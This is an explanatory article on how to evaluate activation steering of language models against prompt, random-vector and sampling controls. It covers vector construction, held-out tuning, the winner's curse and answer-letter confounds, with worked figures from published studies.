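# Evaluating activation steering against prompt and sampling controls

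## What activation steering is and what a claimed gain means

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by adding a vector to the numbers it computes internally (its activations) as it runs, without changing its trained weights. Researchers have used it to raise truthfulness, to make refusals more or less frequent, and to turn conversations towards weddings. The usual evidence is a gain, meaning that the steered model scores higher than the same model without steering. This gain may come from the chosen vector, but it may also come from heavy tuning, the scoring format, the disturbance that any vector of that size would cause, or luck in sampling. Adding a sentence to the prompt might also have achieved as much.

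### From tokens to text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with a fixed length. The length is 1,600 in GPT-2-XL, the small model on which Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, first tried their method. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it twice. Attention brings in information from the tokens so far, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP) then works on each token's vector separately. In simplified form:

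m = h + Attention(h, vectors of earlier tokens)

h at the next layer = m + MLP(m)

Activations are the vectors of numbers that a model computes at each layer for each token. Researchers usually steer the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to.

After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The generating program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

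The rule for picking matters a good deal in an evaluation. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer every time, apart from small numerical effects of the hardware. Sampling draws a token at random, after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened the probabilities. With scores z and temperature T, token i has probability

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

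For two tokens with scores 2 and 1, the first has probability 0.73 at temperature T = 1, 0.88 at T = 0.5 and 0.62 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

### The steering step

Steering changes one line of this computation. At a chosen layer, and at chosen token positions, the program replaces h with

h′ = h + α·v

Here v is the steering vector and α, the strength, is a single number that multiplies it. A negative α steers in the opposite direction. Later layers use h′ instead of h. Later tokens draw on the altered position through attention, and any changed word becomes part of the text that the model continues, so steering at one position can affect text far beyond it.

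The equation does not specify when to add v. Turner and colleagues added it at the front of the prompt. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) added it at every position after the user's prompt. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) added it only while the model generated text. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered a short span starting at the final prompt token, sometimes that token alone. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the behavioural effect and harmed general abilities less than steering throughout.

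The added vector can be very large. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) measured how much the activations at a layer changed when a correct prompt replaced a scrambled one. In their two test settings, the effective steering vectors at that layer were 77 and 26 times as long as this change. When they shrank the vectors to the same length as the change, almost all of the effect disappeared. A vector many times longer than the change from a prompt could plausibly alter a model's answers whatever its direction, which is one reason to run controls.

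### Building the vector

The simplest way to build a steering vector uses one pair of prompts. Turner and colleagues ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the second set from the first. They called their method activation addition. A wedding vector built the same way raised the share of GPT-2-XL completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90% at the best layer. Some earlier methods ran a separate gradient descent search for each vector.

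A single pair carries a lot of accident with it: "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery and colleagues introduced in December 2023, averages over hundreds of pairs. Both members of a pair contain the same multiple-choice question. One ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, the other with the letter of the opposite answer. With N pairs, CAA computes

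v = (1/N) Σ [a(q, y⁺) − a(q, y⁻)]

where a is the activation at the chosen layer and at the answer letter, q is the question, and y⁺ and y⁻ are the two letters. An invented model with two numbers per token shows the arithmetic:

| Question | With behaviour | Without behaviour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1) | (1, 2) | (3, −1) |
| 2 | (2, 3) | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |
| 3 | (3, 5) | (1, 5) | (2, 0) |

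The mean difference is v = (2, 0). The first number rises with the behaviour in every pair, so its change remains after averaging, while the changes in the second number cancel out. If the activation is h = (1, 4) at some point during generation, steering with α = 1.5 gives h′ = (4, 4), and α = −1 gives (−1, 4). Real vectors have thousands of entries, and the changes never cancel this cleanly. Anything else that differs consistently within the pairs also stays in v. For instance, if the answer showing the behaviour were always labelled A, v would partly represent "A rather than B". Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) randomised the letters for this reason in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*.

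Researchers have several other ways to make v:

- Inference-time intervention (ITI), which Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, published in June 2023, acts on attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention step. The team trained a probe (a simple linear classifier) on each head to tell true answers from false ones, kept the heads with the most accurate probes, and shifted their outputs from the average for false answers towards the average for true ones.
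- Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, mostly used the first principal component of the paired differences, meaning the single direction along which they vary most. Besides adding and subtracting v, they tried projecting it out, which removes whatever part of h lies along v.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations into many features, few of them active at once, and the direction of one feature can serve as v. Early benchmark results for these vectors were poor. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later brought them close to a light form of fine-tuning by choosing and labelling the features with supervision.
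- Other methods learn the edit by optimisation, in the way one trains a network. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, give representation fine-tuning as the main example.

The success of steering also depends on the text the activations come from. Ye and colleagues changed only this text and kept the steering step fixed. Average success ranged from about 20% with vectors from answers that displayed the behaviour to 48% with vectors from the last token of a prompt that asked for it.

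### Why a prompt is the natural rival

Turner and colleagues called prompt engineering "the most obvious way to steer a model", though one of limited reliability. A prompt also changes activations. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measure this change by computing the activations for the same response with and without the steering instruction in the prompt, then taking the difference. The difference is large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas the usual α·v is the same at every token. Zhu and Zhu proved a narrower link for a single attention head. Under certain conditions and with the surrounding activations held fixed, a suitable change to one existing token's vector reproduces exactly the head's output after an extra prompt token. They did not extend the equivalence to a whole model.

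A prompt also needs no access to the model's internals, so it works on commercial models that outsiders can use only through an interface, and anyone can try ten wordings in an afternoon. Vectors take up less memory than prompts, but both take up so little that efficiency is a weak reason to choose vectors. Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, estimated that, for a typical 7-billion-parameter model and a context of 4,096 tokens, a 100-token instruction adds about 2.5% to the memory used by the context and a vector adds about 0.02%. Wu recommends starting with a prompting baseline, partly because prompting beat the vector methods on *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering. The arguments for vectors are that hostile text in the input can override an instruction and that α allows finer adjustment than wording does.

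### Five things that "it worked" can mean

Most evaluations reduce behaviour to a rate. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly, and refusal rate is the share of requests it declines. *SteerCheck* (2026), a study of how to audit steering, notes that the early papers establish that interventions change outputs. Attributing a change in a rate to a labelled direction requires further controls. A reported gain can involve at least five different claims, each with its own comparison run.

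1. **The output changed.** The comparison is the same model on the same prompts with α = 0.
2. **It changed more than under a random push.** A random-direction control adds a random vector of matched size at the same places. In the example above, v = (2, 0) has length 2, and so does (1.2, 1.6), which would do as a control.
3. **It changed more than words achieve.** A prompt control tries to produce the behaviour with an instruction or worked examples and no vector.
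4. **It changed more than resampling explains.** A sampling control reruns the unsteered model with fresh random draws. A model that gets each of 100 questions right with probability 0.6 will usually score somewhere between 50 and 70, so a gain of four points in one run means little. If the steered model had several attempts per question, the unsteered one needs as many.
5. **It holds on new data and models.** The experimenter freezes the vector, layer and strength and runs them on questions that played no part in choosing them, then repeats the whole procedure on another model.

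A result can pass one of these tests and fail the next. The ITI experiments are old and used models that are weak by present standards, but they include some version of nearly every run these tests require. Li and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and multiplied truthfulness by informativeness so that a model could not score well by answering "I have no comment" to every question. LLaMA-7B scored 30.5% without steering and 42.3% with it. Steering along a random direction, at the best strength they found, scored 31.2%. This favours the chosen direction, but the random one disturbed the model's next-token probabilities much less, so the two interventions were not well matched.

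In a separate comparison, in which each method could use 5% of the questions, a prompt with worked examples did better than ITI, reaching 49.5% against 43.5%. The two together reached 51.4%, so the vector may still have added a little.

Random token choice cannot explain these gains, because the model generated its answers by greedy decoding. The score could still depend on which questions went into the fitting set. There is fairly good evidence that the gains carry over to new data. With the same directions and settings, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real search queries), from 89.6% to 91.1% on the trivia set TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on the exam-style benchmark MMLU. The evidence from Alpaca and Vicuna that ITI works on new models is weaker, because both are fine-tuned versions of LLaMA and the team found new directions for each. ITI doubled Alpaca's TruthfulQA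 score from 32.5% to 65.1% and also improved Vicuna's.

Whether steering beats prompting can also depend on the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues tested CAA and system prompts, separately and together, on Llama 2 13B Chat. They measured the average probability of the answer that matched the behaviour, using 50 questions per behaviour. The vector alone beat the instruction alone on four of seven behaviours and lost on three. For hallucination, the average probability was 0.78 with the vector and 0.52 with the instruction; for a preference for immediate reward, it was 0.66 with the vector and 0.81 with the instruction.

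Even a claim that steering changed the output needs care, because an average can hide movement in both directions. Tan and colleagues applied CAA to 40 datasets and found several in which almost half of the inputs moved the wrong way. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, still describe CAA as the standard construction and as fragile for this reason. Specificity is the claim that an effect belongs to the named direction and not to any push of similar size. It can hold in one model and fail in another. Shih and colleagues found that in a Llama model only the intended vector moved answers clearly towards the target, while in a Qwen model a vector of the same length built for a different task did as well. They tested the two models on different tasks, so it is hard to tell whether the model or the task made the difference.

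## Choosing the layer, strength and direction before the test

All of these comparisons need one fixed intervention, and an experimenter has many to choose from. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) lists fourteen settings in one steering pipeline, and its main experiments vary only two of them. Even two settings can take many runs. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tried 22 layers at five strengths each, or 110 steered runs for each behaviour on each model. An experimenter who makes all 110 runs on the test questions and reports the highest score will probably overstate the gain, because the highest score is partly due to luck.

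### Three sets of data

The standard protection is to split the data into three sets before steering anything. The first supplies the examples used to build the vector. The second, the selection set, is used to compare layers, strengths and any other undecided settings. The experimenter then fixes the operating point (the layer, token positions and strength) and runs it once on the third, the test set. If the experimenter adjusts the strength after seeing the test score, the test set becomes more selection data, and a valid test needs new questions.

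*When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026), a study of models that write peer reviews, follows this pattern. It built one of its vectors from 5,000 papers, chose the layers and strength using 100 separate paper–review pairs, and ran the evaluation on papers in neither set. The search compared six choices of layers at a strength of 0.10, then tested eight strengths on the best choice, which was the last layer alone. This takes 14 runs instead of the 48 a full grid would need, but it can miss a layer that works best at another strength.

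Selection sets are often small. Hundia and colleagues used 300 multiple-choice questions per behaviour to build the vector, 50 to choose the settings and 50 to test. At a true accuracy of 80%, a score on 50 questions has a standard error of 5.7 points, so the search will often miss the best setting. If the test questions were not used in the search, missing the best setting lowers the reported score rather than inflating it.

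Hundia and colleagues also shortened the search by ranking the layers first. For each layer, they projected the training activations onto the steering vector and divided the gap between the two groups' means by their typical spread. A higher number means cleaner separation. For example, a gap of 2 and a spread of 0.65 give about 3.1. Steering only at the three highest-ranked layers takes 15 runs instead of 110. This kept a median of 97% of the full search's gain on multiple-choice questions, and 90% to 100% on free text. But for sycophancy (agreeing with the user whatever the facts) on Llama-3.1-8B, the setting chosen this way scored 0.82 on the test, below the unsteered model's 0.86.

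The search also needs a rule for choosing the best setting. Maximising the behaviour alone favours strengths that wreck the text. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) recommends finding the strength at which output clearly degenerates, then choosing the most effective lower strength that stays within a set limit on quality loss. For free text, Hundia and colleagues accepted a strength only if more than 28 of 32 responses passed a fluency check. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) uses the largest strength that keeps the shift in next-token probabilities, measured by KL divergence, under a limit.

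Test questions can leak into tuning even when the experimenter tries to keep them separate. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, tuned strength on a separate half of their sycophancy questions because choosing it on the test data "would inflate the results". They repeated the tuning with five random seeds, kept the strength that won most often, and tested it with three seeds. Tuning and test questions never overlapped within a seed, but by the team's own reconstruction, 18 to 22 of the 150 test questions in each run had helped to tune the strength under another seed. Setting the test questions aside once, before any random splitting, prevents this. The team did keep both answer orders of each question in the same half, which prevents another common leak.

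### What the best of 40 costs

Suppose an experimenter tries 40 settings on a test set of 500 questions, and every setting has a true accuracy of 90%. The standard error of one score is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) = 0.0134, or 1.3 points

On average, the largest of 40 independent draws from a normal distribution is about 2.16 standard errors above the mean. The best setting will therefore look about 2.16 × 1.34 = 2.9 points better than it is. If the unsteered model also has a true accuracy of 90%, a vector that does nothing will appear to cut the error rate from 10% to about 7%.

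This figure assumes independent errors, and the 40 settings all answer the same 500 questions. If those questions happen to be easy, every setting scores high, and so does the unsteered model. That shared luck cannot make one setting beat another, and it cancels when the experimenter subtracts the unsteered score. Only questions on which the settings disagree can produce a lucky winner. If the scores of any two settings have correlation ρ, the expected overstatement is roughly

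2.9 × √(1 − ρ) points

This gives 2.1 points at ρ = 0.5 and 1.3 at ρ = 0.8. A model steered at one layer answers most questions the same way at neighbouring strengths, so the true figure will usually be well under 2.9. It is still large enough to matter when the claimed gain is two or three points.

Auction theorists call this effect the winner's curse, and *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies the term to language model leaderboards. Larger selection sets reduce the effect. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examines systems that repeatedly propose changes and keep those that score well. After 19 rounds, the gain on the selection set exceeded the gain on held-out questions by 10.8 points on average with the smallest selection set and 1.8 with the largest.

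A study that has tuned on its benchmark can partly make up for it by also testing on held-out data. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) chose its steering strength on When2Call, the same benchmark on which it reported results. It then fitted the direction and strength on one half of a different benchmark and tested them on the other half, so the second result deserves more weight.

### Equal effort for every method

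Using a clean test set removes the effect of luck in selecting a setting, but not the effect of unequal tuning effort. If 40 settings differ in quality, searching among them finds a better one, and the improvement holds on new questions. Comparing the best of 40 vectors with a prompt that someone wrote in a minute, without trying alternatives, therefore partly measures the difference in effort.

Every method should therefore get the same selection questions and a similar number of attempts. An attempt is one wording or set of worked examples for a prompt, or one layer and strength for a rival steering method. These attempts aren't equivalent, so an exact match is impossible, but a paper can at least report how many each method got.

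Tuning effort is hard to compare when a study copies scores from earlier papers. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) steers at most 100 individual entries of the activations instead of whole vectors. The paper reports running the same search for its own method and all competing methods. But for Llama-2-7B-Chat, the competing methods' scores on three of the five reasoning tasks come from earlier publications, so other researchers did the tuning for those scores.

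The paper's results also suggest that a modest search can be enough. Choosing settings with only 100 validation samples gave an average accuracy of 61.0% on the five tasks, compared with 61.3% for the full search and 56.0% without steering. The paper does not specify which questions the full search used, so some of the 0.3-point difference could come from choosing settings that happened to score well on the test questions.

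### The text behind the vector

Choosing the direction involves decisions that many papers treat as setup. Ye and colleagues varied both the source text and the token position at which they recorded the activations. They used three instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B) and 20 target behaviours. Eleven targets were things to mention, such as coffee, seven were tones or styles, and the other two were refusing and talking nonsense.

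Each vector came from 16 texts. The steered model then answered generic questions such as "What supports creativity?", and a judge model counted a success only if the answer showed the target behaviour and remained readable. The team ran the same search over layers and strengths for every source. Average success, in per cent, was:

| Text | Token position | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
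| Prompt only | Last | 33.6 | 50.6 | 58.6 |
| Prompt only | Mean of all | 16.4 | 40.0 | 43.5 |
| Prompt and answer | Last | 6.0 | 21.0 | 47.3 |
| Prompt and answer | Mean of all | 23.1 | 52.7 | 52.1 |
| Answer only | Last | 7.8 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| Answer only | Mean of all | 11.9 | 19.3 | 28.1 |

On all three models, the last token works better for a bare prompt and the mean works better for a prompt with an answer. For an answer alone, the last token works better on Qwen and Gemma, while the mean works better on Llama. Ye and colleagues think the useful signal is the model's state just before it produces the behaviour. To test this, they wrote prompts with an instruction, three worked examples and an answer that breaks off just before the target word, as in "I feel less stressed with my". Vectors from the last token of these prompts did better still, at 38.9%, 64.0% and 62.5%.

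Such a state also carries information about the final question and the half-finished sentence. Subtracting the activations for just those two parts, without the instruction and examples, removes much of this information. For mean vectors on Gemma, success was 86.3% with this subtraction, 60.1% after subtracting ordinary negative examples, and 28.8% with no subtraction.

All these figures are the best scores from a search on the evaluation questions, so they are probably too high. To check this, the team chose both layers and the strength on some questions and tested on others, over five random splits. The advantage of the prompt's last token over averaged answers was then 19.8 points on Llama (21.7 in the main results), 28.7 on Qwen (31.3) and 28.1 on Gemma (30.5). The difference between sources is therefore mostly real. The check is weaker evidence about the absolute scores, because selection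 inflates them for both sources.

Hundia and colleagues found a similar pattern in their free-text experiments. Averaged over five behaviours and three models, the best layer scored 0.95 on a 0-to-1 scale with vectors from the end of the prompt, 0.89 with averaged response tokens and 0.71 with the last response token. An experimenter who tries all six rows of the table above has six times as many settings to choose from, so the choice of row belongs in the selection stage with layer and strength.

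### One strength under three tests

Most steering studies tune for the conditions in which they test. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) ask whether a single fixed setting still works when conditions change. They compare CAA, a version of ITI, and two methods based on principal components. They list six models: Llama-2-7B, its chat version, Llama-2-13B-Chat, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The main results cover four of these models and eight behaviours.

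Each model has one steering layer. For each method and model, the team selects the strength that gives the best overall control on calibration questions from all the behaviours, preferring a stable region of the curve to an isolated peak. That strength then stays fixed through three gates:

| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Control | The matching answer has an average probability of at least 0.70, up by at least 0.15; accuracy rises by at least 0.05; the variance of the effect across questions is at most 0.02 |
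| Retained ability | Average accuracy on four general benchmarks falls by no more than 0.02 |
| Robustness | Under the worst change to the prompt, the probability of the matching answer stays at or above 80% of its original value |

The published verdicts cover CAA and ITI on refusal questions. Neither method passed the control gate on any model, while CAA passed the ability gate on all four models and ITI on none. The control gate is demanding because its variance limit of 0.02 is a standard deviation of 0.14, so an average gain of 0.15 has to be very even across questions. Based on the rounded scores for the other behaviours, no method would pass it on any model. The team set the thresholds by inspecting development data, and others could reasonably choose different ones.

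The underlying scores are more informative than the verdicts. For hallucination, with and without a prompt that assigns the model a role, accuracy was:

| Model | Unsteered | CAA | CAA, role prompt | ITI | ITI, role prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
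| Gemma-7B | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

CAA gained 26 points on the smaller Llama, four on Qwen and none on the larger Llama. Role prompts reversed 14 of those 26 points, and 22 of the 30 points that ITI gained. On refusal questions, role prompts raised CAA's accuracy from 0.76 to 0.88 on the larger Llama but lowered it from 0.82 to 0.68 on Qwen.

These numbers are rough for several reasons. The scores mostly move in steps of 0.02, which suggests about 50 test questions. With that many, the standard error is around 7 points, and Qwen's gain amounts to two questions. Llama-2-7B-Chat's hallucination scores are all identical to its scores on corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), so one set was probably copied by mistake. The tables for changed prompts have no unsteered row, so we can't tell whether a role prompt weakens the vector's effect or just changes how the model answers.

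The missing row matters most for the robustness gate. Its hardest test encodes the question in Base64, a scheme that turns text into strings of letters and digits. The probability of the matching answer then fell to about 0.5 nearly everywhere, the score for guessing between two options. For CAA on refusal, Llama-2-13B-Chat fell from 0.75 to 0.48 and failed, while Gemma-7B fell from 0.58 to 0.48, keeping 83% of its original value, and passed. This was the only pass among the eight published verdicts, and it seems to reflect weak initial control more than robustness.

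Calibration may also have produced poor settings. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the main principal-component method lowered the probability of the matching answer on seven of the eight behaviours, even though the available strengths included zero, which would have left that probability unchanged. Freezing a setting before the test prevents further tuning but doesn't ensure that the setting is good.

The models are old by late-2026 standards, and every test is multiple-choice. The study is good evidence that a fixed setting can work on one model and do little on another, but weaker evidence about how often this happens in current models that write free text.

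### When retuning is fair

The practical case for retuning is strong because the same α can be a small change in one model and a ruinously large one in another. Kelkar and colleagues searched strengths from 500 to 5,000 on Gemma 2 27B but from 50 to 500 on Qwen 3 32B, because Qwen's activations at the chosen layer have much smaller norms. The best strength for Feng and colleagues' method ranged from 8 to 100 across tasks and models. If a vector fails at a strength carried over from another model, the problem may be the strength rather than the direction.

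Retuning for each new task or model is fair when the claim is about a recipe, meaning a method for building the vector, a grid of settings to search and a rule for selecting among them. The recipe stays the same, but each task or model has its own selection questions, and every baseline can be retuned to the same extent. The result then shows that the recipe transfers, but not that any particular setting does.

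Choosing a new strength for each test condition is unfair when the claim concerns a setting that someone will install and leave alone. An operator cannot change the strength each time a user rephrases a request or assigns the model a role, so the evaluation should not change it either. Many studies fix some settings and tune others. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used α = 3 for all six models, chose the layers separately for each model, and kept each model's settings the same on both safety benchmarks. This design tests whether a setting carries over between the two benchmarks, but not whether it carries over between models.

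## Choosing the outcome: answer options, free text and automatic judges

After fixing the intervention, the experimenter has to choose what to measure. The same steered model can look much improved on one measure and unchanged on another, so this choice also belongs before the test. Steering papers mostly use four outcomes:

| Outcome | How the experimenter gets it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
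| Option probability | Read the model's probability for each answer letter | Whether the answer changes |
| Chosen answer | Take the most probable letter | Shifts too small to change the choice |
| Exact-match accuracy | Let the model write, extract its final answer and compare it with the key | Right answers in an unexpected format |
| Judge-scored free text | Let the model write, then have an LLM judge (a second language model) score the text | Whatever the judge gets wrong |

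### Probabilities that rise while answers stay the same

Suppose a test has four questions with two options each, and one option in each pair matches the target behaviour:

| Question | Probability of matching option, unsteered | Steered | Picks matching option, unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | No | No |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.45 | No | No |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.95 | Yes | Yes |

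The average probability rises from 0.40 to 0.65, but no probability crosses 0.5, so under greedy decoding the model gives the same four answers as before. If steering instead moved all four probabilities from 0.49 to 0.51, the average would rise by only 0.02, but every answer would change.

Which number matters depends on how people will run the model. With sampling at temperature 1, the average probability is also the expected share of matching answers, so users would see the 25-point gain, but they wouldn't see it with greedy decoding. Panickssery and colleagues reported their CAA results on Llama 2 as average probabilities, so we can't tell from them how many answers changed.

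Many papers instead use a logarithmic scale, subtracting one option's log probability from the other's. This scale gives a lot of weight to changes in probabilities near zero. With two options, raising one option's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 adds about 2.3, and so does raising it from 0.24 to 0.76, but only the second increase changes which option is more likely.

Some programs also rescale the option probabilities so that they sum to one. If the model gives A a probability of 0.002 and B 0.001, rescaling turns these into 0.67 and 0.33, even though the model would write neither letter 99.7% of the time. Reporting the total probability on the answer letters, with and without steering, shows when this happens.

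Exact-match accuracy avoids these problems because the model has to write its answer, but it can mislead when steering changes the answer's format. A model that starts writing "twelve" where the key has "12" loses marks without getting worse at arithmetic. Similarly, a program that counts refusals by searching for one stock apology will miss refusals worded differently. The experimenter can check for this by reading a sample of the answers that the program marked wrong or could not parse.

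### Does the effect follow the meaning or the letter?

An answer encoding is the way a test shows and scores the possible answers, such as which answer is labelled A. If "expected" is always option C, both when the experimenter builds the vector and when they test it, a push towards "expected" and a push towards the letter C produce the same score. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), Gao, Peng and colleagues separate these effects with a method they call cross-encoding evaluation.

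Their main dataset is NormBank, a collection of everyday situations labelled taboo, normal or expected. The label depends on context. For example, cooking on a boat is taboo for the engineer but expected of the chef. The test has five steps.

1. Build the vector. The prompts list A = taboo, B = normal and C = expected, and end with "Answer:". To steer from taboo towards expected, the team applies CAA to pairs of expected and taboo situations, using the activations at the last prompt token. It does the same for taboo to normal and for normal to expected, with up to 2,048 pairs each.
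2. Freeze the vector, the layer (about three-quarters of the way through the model), the token position and the strength.
3. Relabel the options on new situations, for example A = expected, B = taboo, C = normal. Three labels fit three letters in six ways, which leaves five relabellings.
4. Compute two changes from the same steered run. The meaning effect is the change in log P(A) − log P(B), because A now stands for expected and B for taboo. The letter effect is the change in log P(C) − log P(A), because C stood for expected and A for taboo when the team built the vector. The paper calls these the semantic-label effect and the extraction-index effect.
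5. Subtract the average change that five random vectors of the same length produce.

Averaged over the three kinds of vector and four models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B), the results were:

| A / B / C in the test | Letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
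| Normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Under the original labels, the letter effect and the meaning effect are equal by definition. An effect of 4.63 multiplies the odds of the target letter over the other by about 100, and an experimenter who tested only those labels would report strong control over a social judgement. After relabelling, the letter effect is larger than the meaning effect in all five rows.

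The vectors probably carry some meaning. Suppose a vector affected only the letters, raising the old target letter and lowering the old source letter by equal amounts. In the second and third rows, where every label has a new letter, the meaning effect would be minus half the letter effect, or about −1.5. The measured values, −0.33 and −0.97, are both higher.

In this first test A is always in the top row, so the vector might be pushing towards a row and not a letter. To check, Gao and colleagues combined the six labellings with six row orders and three sets of symbols (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3), counting C, Z and 3 as the same "letter". The average effects over these 108 conditions, without subtracting random vectors, were:

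| Model | Meaning | Letter | Row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

An answer option's letter has a larger effect than its row in every model, and a larger effect than its meaning in every model except Qwen. Much of the letter effect is specific to A, B and C. For Mistral, it was 4.68 with those letters, 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with digits.

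The pattern was almost unchanged on the 309 pairs that the unsteered models classified correctly under all six A/B/C labellings. This suggests that the pattern wasn't caused by the models failing to follow the new labels, which was a concern because their unsteered accuracy was only 47% to 51%, where guessing gives 33%.

The letter signal arises because the team recorded activations at the last prompt token, when the model has processed the options and is about to output a letter. Vectors recorded at the end of the scenario, before the options appear, had a 98% smaller letter effect. Their meaning effect was also smaller, so recording earlier did not produce a vector for the judgement itself. Ye and colleagues found the last prompt token a good source of vectors for free text, but in a multiple-choice prompt the choice of letter is strongest at that position.

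### Where the meaning wins

On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the average over the four models again favoured the letter under all five relabellings. Qwen was again the exception, favouring the meaning under all five. On NormBank, a version of ITI favoured the letter in the three models where it produced any gain under the original labels.

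On Social Chemistry 101, in which the model judges actions as bad, ok or good, steering favoured the meaning on average under every relabelling. The difference from NormBank may be partly due to the choice of layer rather than the dataset. In three of the four models, the team steered at an earlier layer on Social Chemistry 101 than on NormBank, and steering halfway through the model slightly favoured the meaning on NormBank too.

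To reduce the influence of the letters, Gao and colleagues built a vector under each of the six labellings and averaged the vectors, so that no letter always went with the same meaning. The averaged vector reduced the letter's advantage over meaning in all four models, and in Llama and Gemma meaning now had the larger effect. It also cut the gain under the original labels from 4.62 to 1.26, but raised the gain when the model had to answer with the label words themselves from 2.85 to 3.91. The test used the same six labellings as the averaged vector, so the result is weak evidence about other formats. With only two options, the check requires just one swap of A and B, so there is little reason to omit it.

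### Multiple choice against written answers

A vector that passes the letter test may still not change what the model writes. Gao and colleagues tested the published CAA vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy in the two Llama 2 chat models, using both multiple-choice and free-text answers. Swapping A and B left the effects of the hallucination and refusal vectors nearly the same size (0.94 to 1.10 times the original), so the letters don't explain those effects. Three LLM judges scored the written answers from 0 to 10 for the behaviour each vector targets.

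| Behaviour | Llama 2 model | Multiple choice, change in log odds | Written answers, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 7B | +2.82 | +0.29 |
| Hallucination | 13B | +3.81 | +2.72 |
| Refusal | 7B | +2.80 | −0.36 |
| Refusal | 13B | +3.76 | +0.10 |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 | +1.74 |
| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 | +0.49 |

Of the six changes in written answers, only those for hallucination in the larger model and sycophancy in the 7B model are statistically clear. Steering for refusal produced a large gain on the multiple-choice test but no increase in written refusals, even though the written test used twice the steering strength. Steering for sycophancy produced no gain on the multiple-choice test, so someone relying on that test would have discarded a vector that worked on the 7B model.

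The refusal result needs some caution. One of the three judges recorded an average change of 0.00 with no visible spread, so the vector may have had little room to add refusals on these questions.

### What a model reports and what it chooses

Two outcomes can give different results even when the experimenter scores them in the same way. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares what four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters report about their appetite for risk with the risks they take. In the behavioural tasks, the models decided how many cards to turn over or how far to pump up a balloon, and going further raised both the reward and the chance of losing it. For self-report, they filled in a personality questionnaire and another about risky activities. The researchers added each steering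 vector at the same layers and strength in both settings.

The team measured how far each effect was from the average effect of eight random vectors, in units of those vectors' spread. It counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 units from that average in the intended direction. Each case in the table combines one way of building the vector, one model, and one task or questionnaire.

| Source of the vector | Choices: cases that count | Questionnaires: cases that count |
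|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person or a personality | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in the task | 16 of 16 | Few; median effect 1.8 units |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the task | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

A vector from trait descriptions makes a model describe itself as a risk-taker without making it take more risks. Raising the steering strength did not change this. Whether an experimenter reports success therefore depends on whether they measure the questionnaire answers or the choices.

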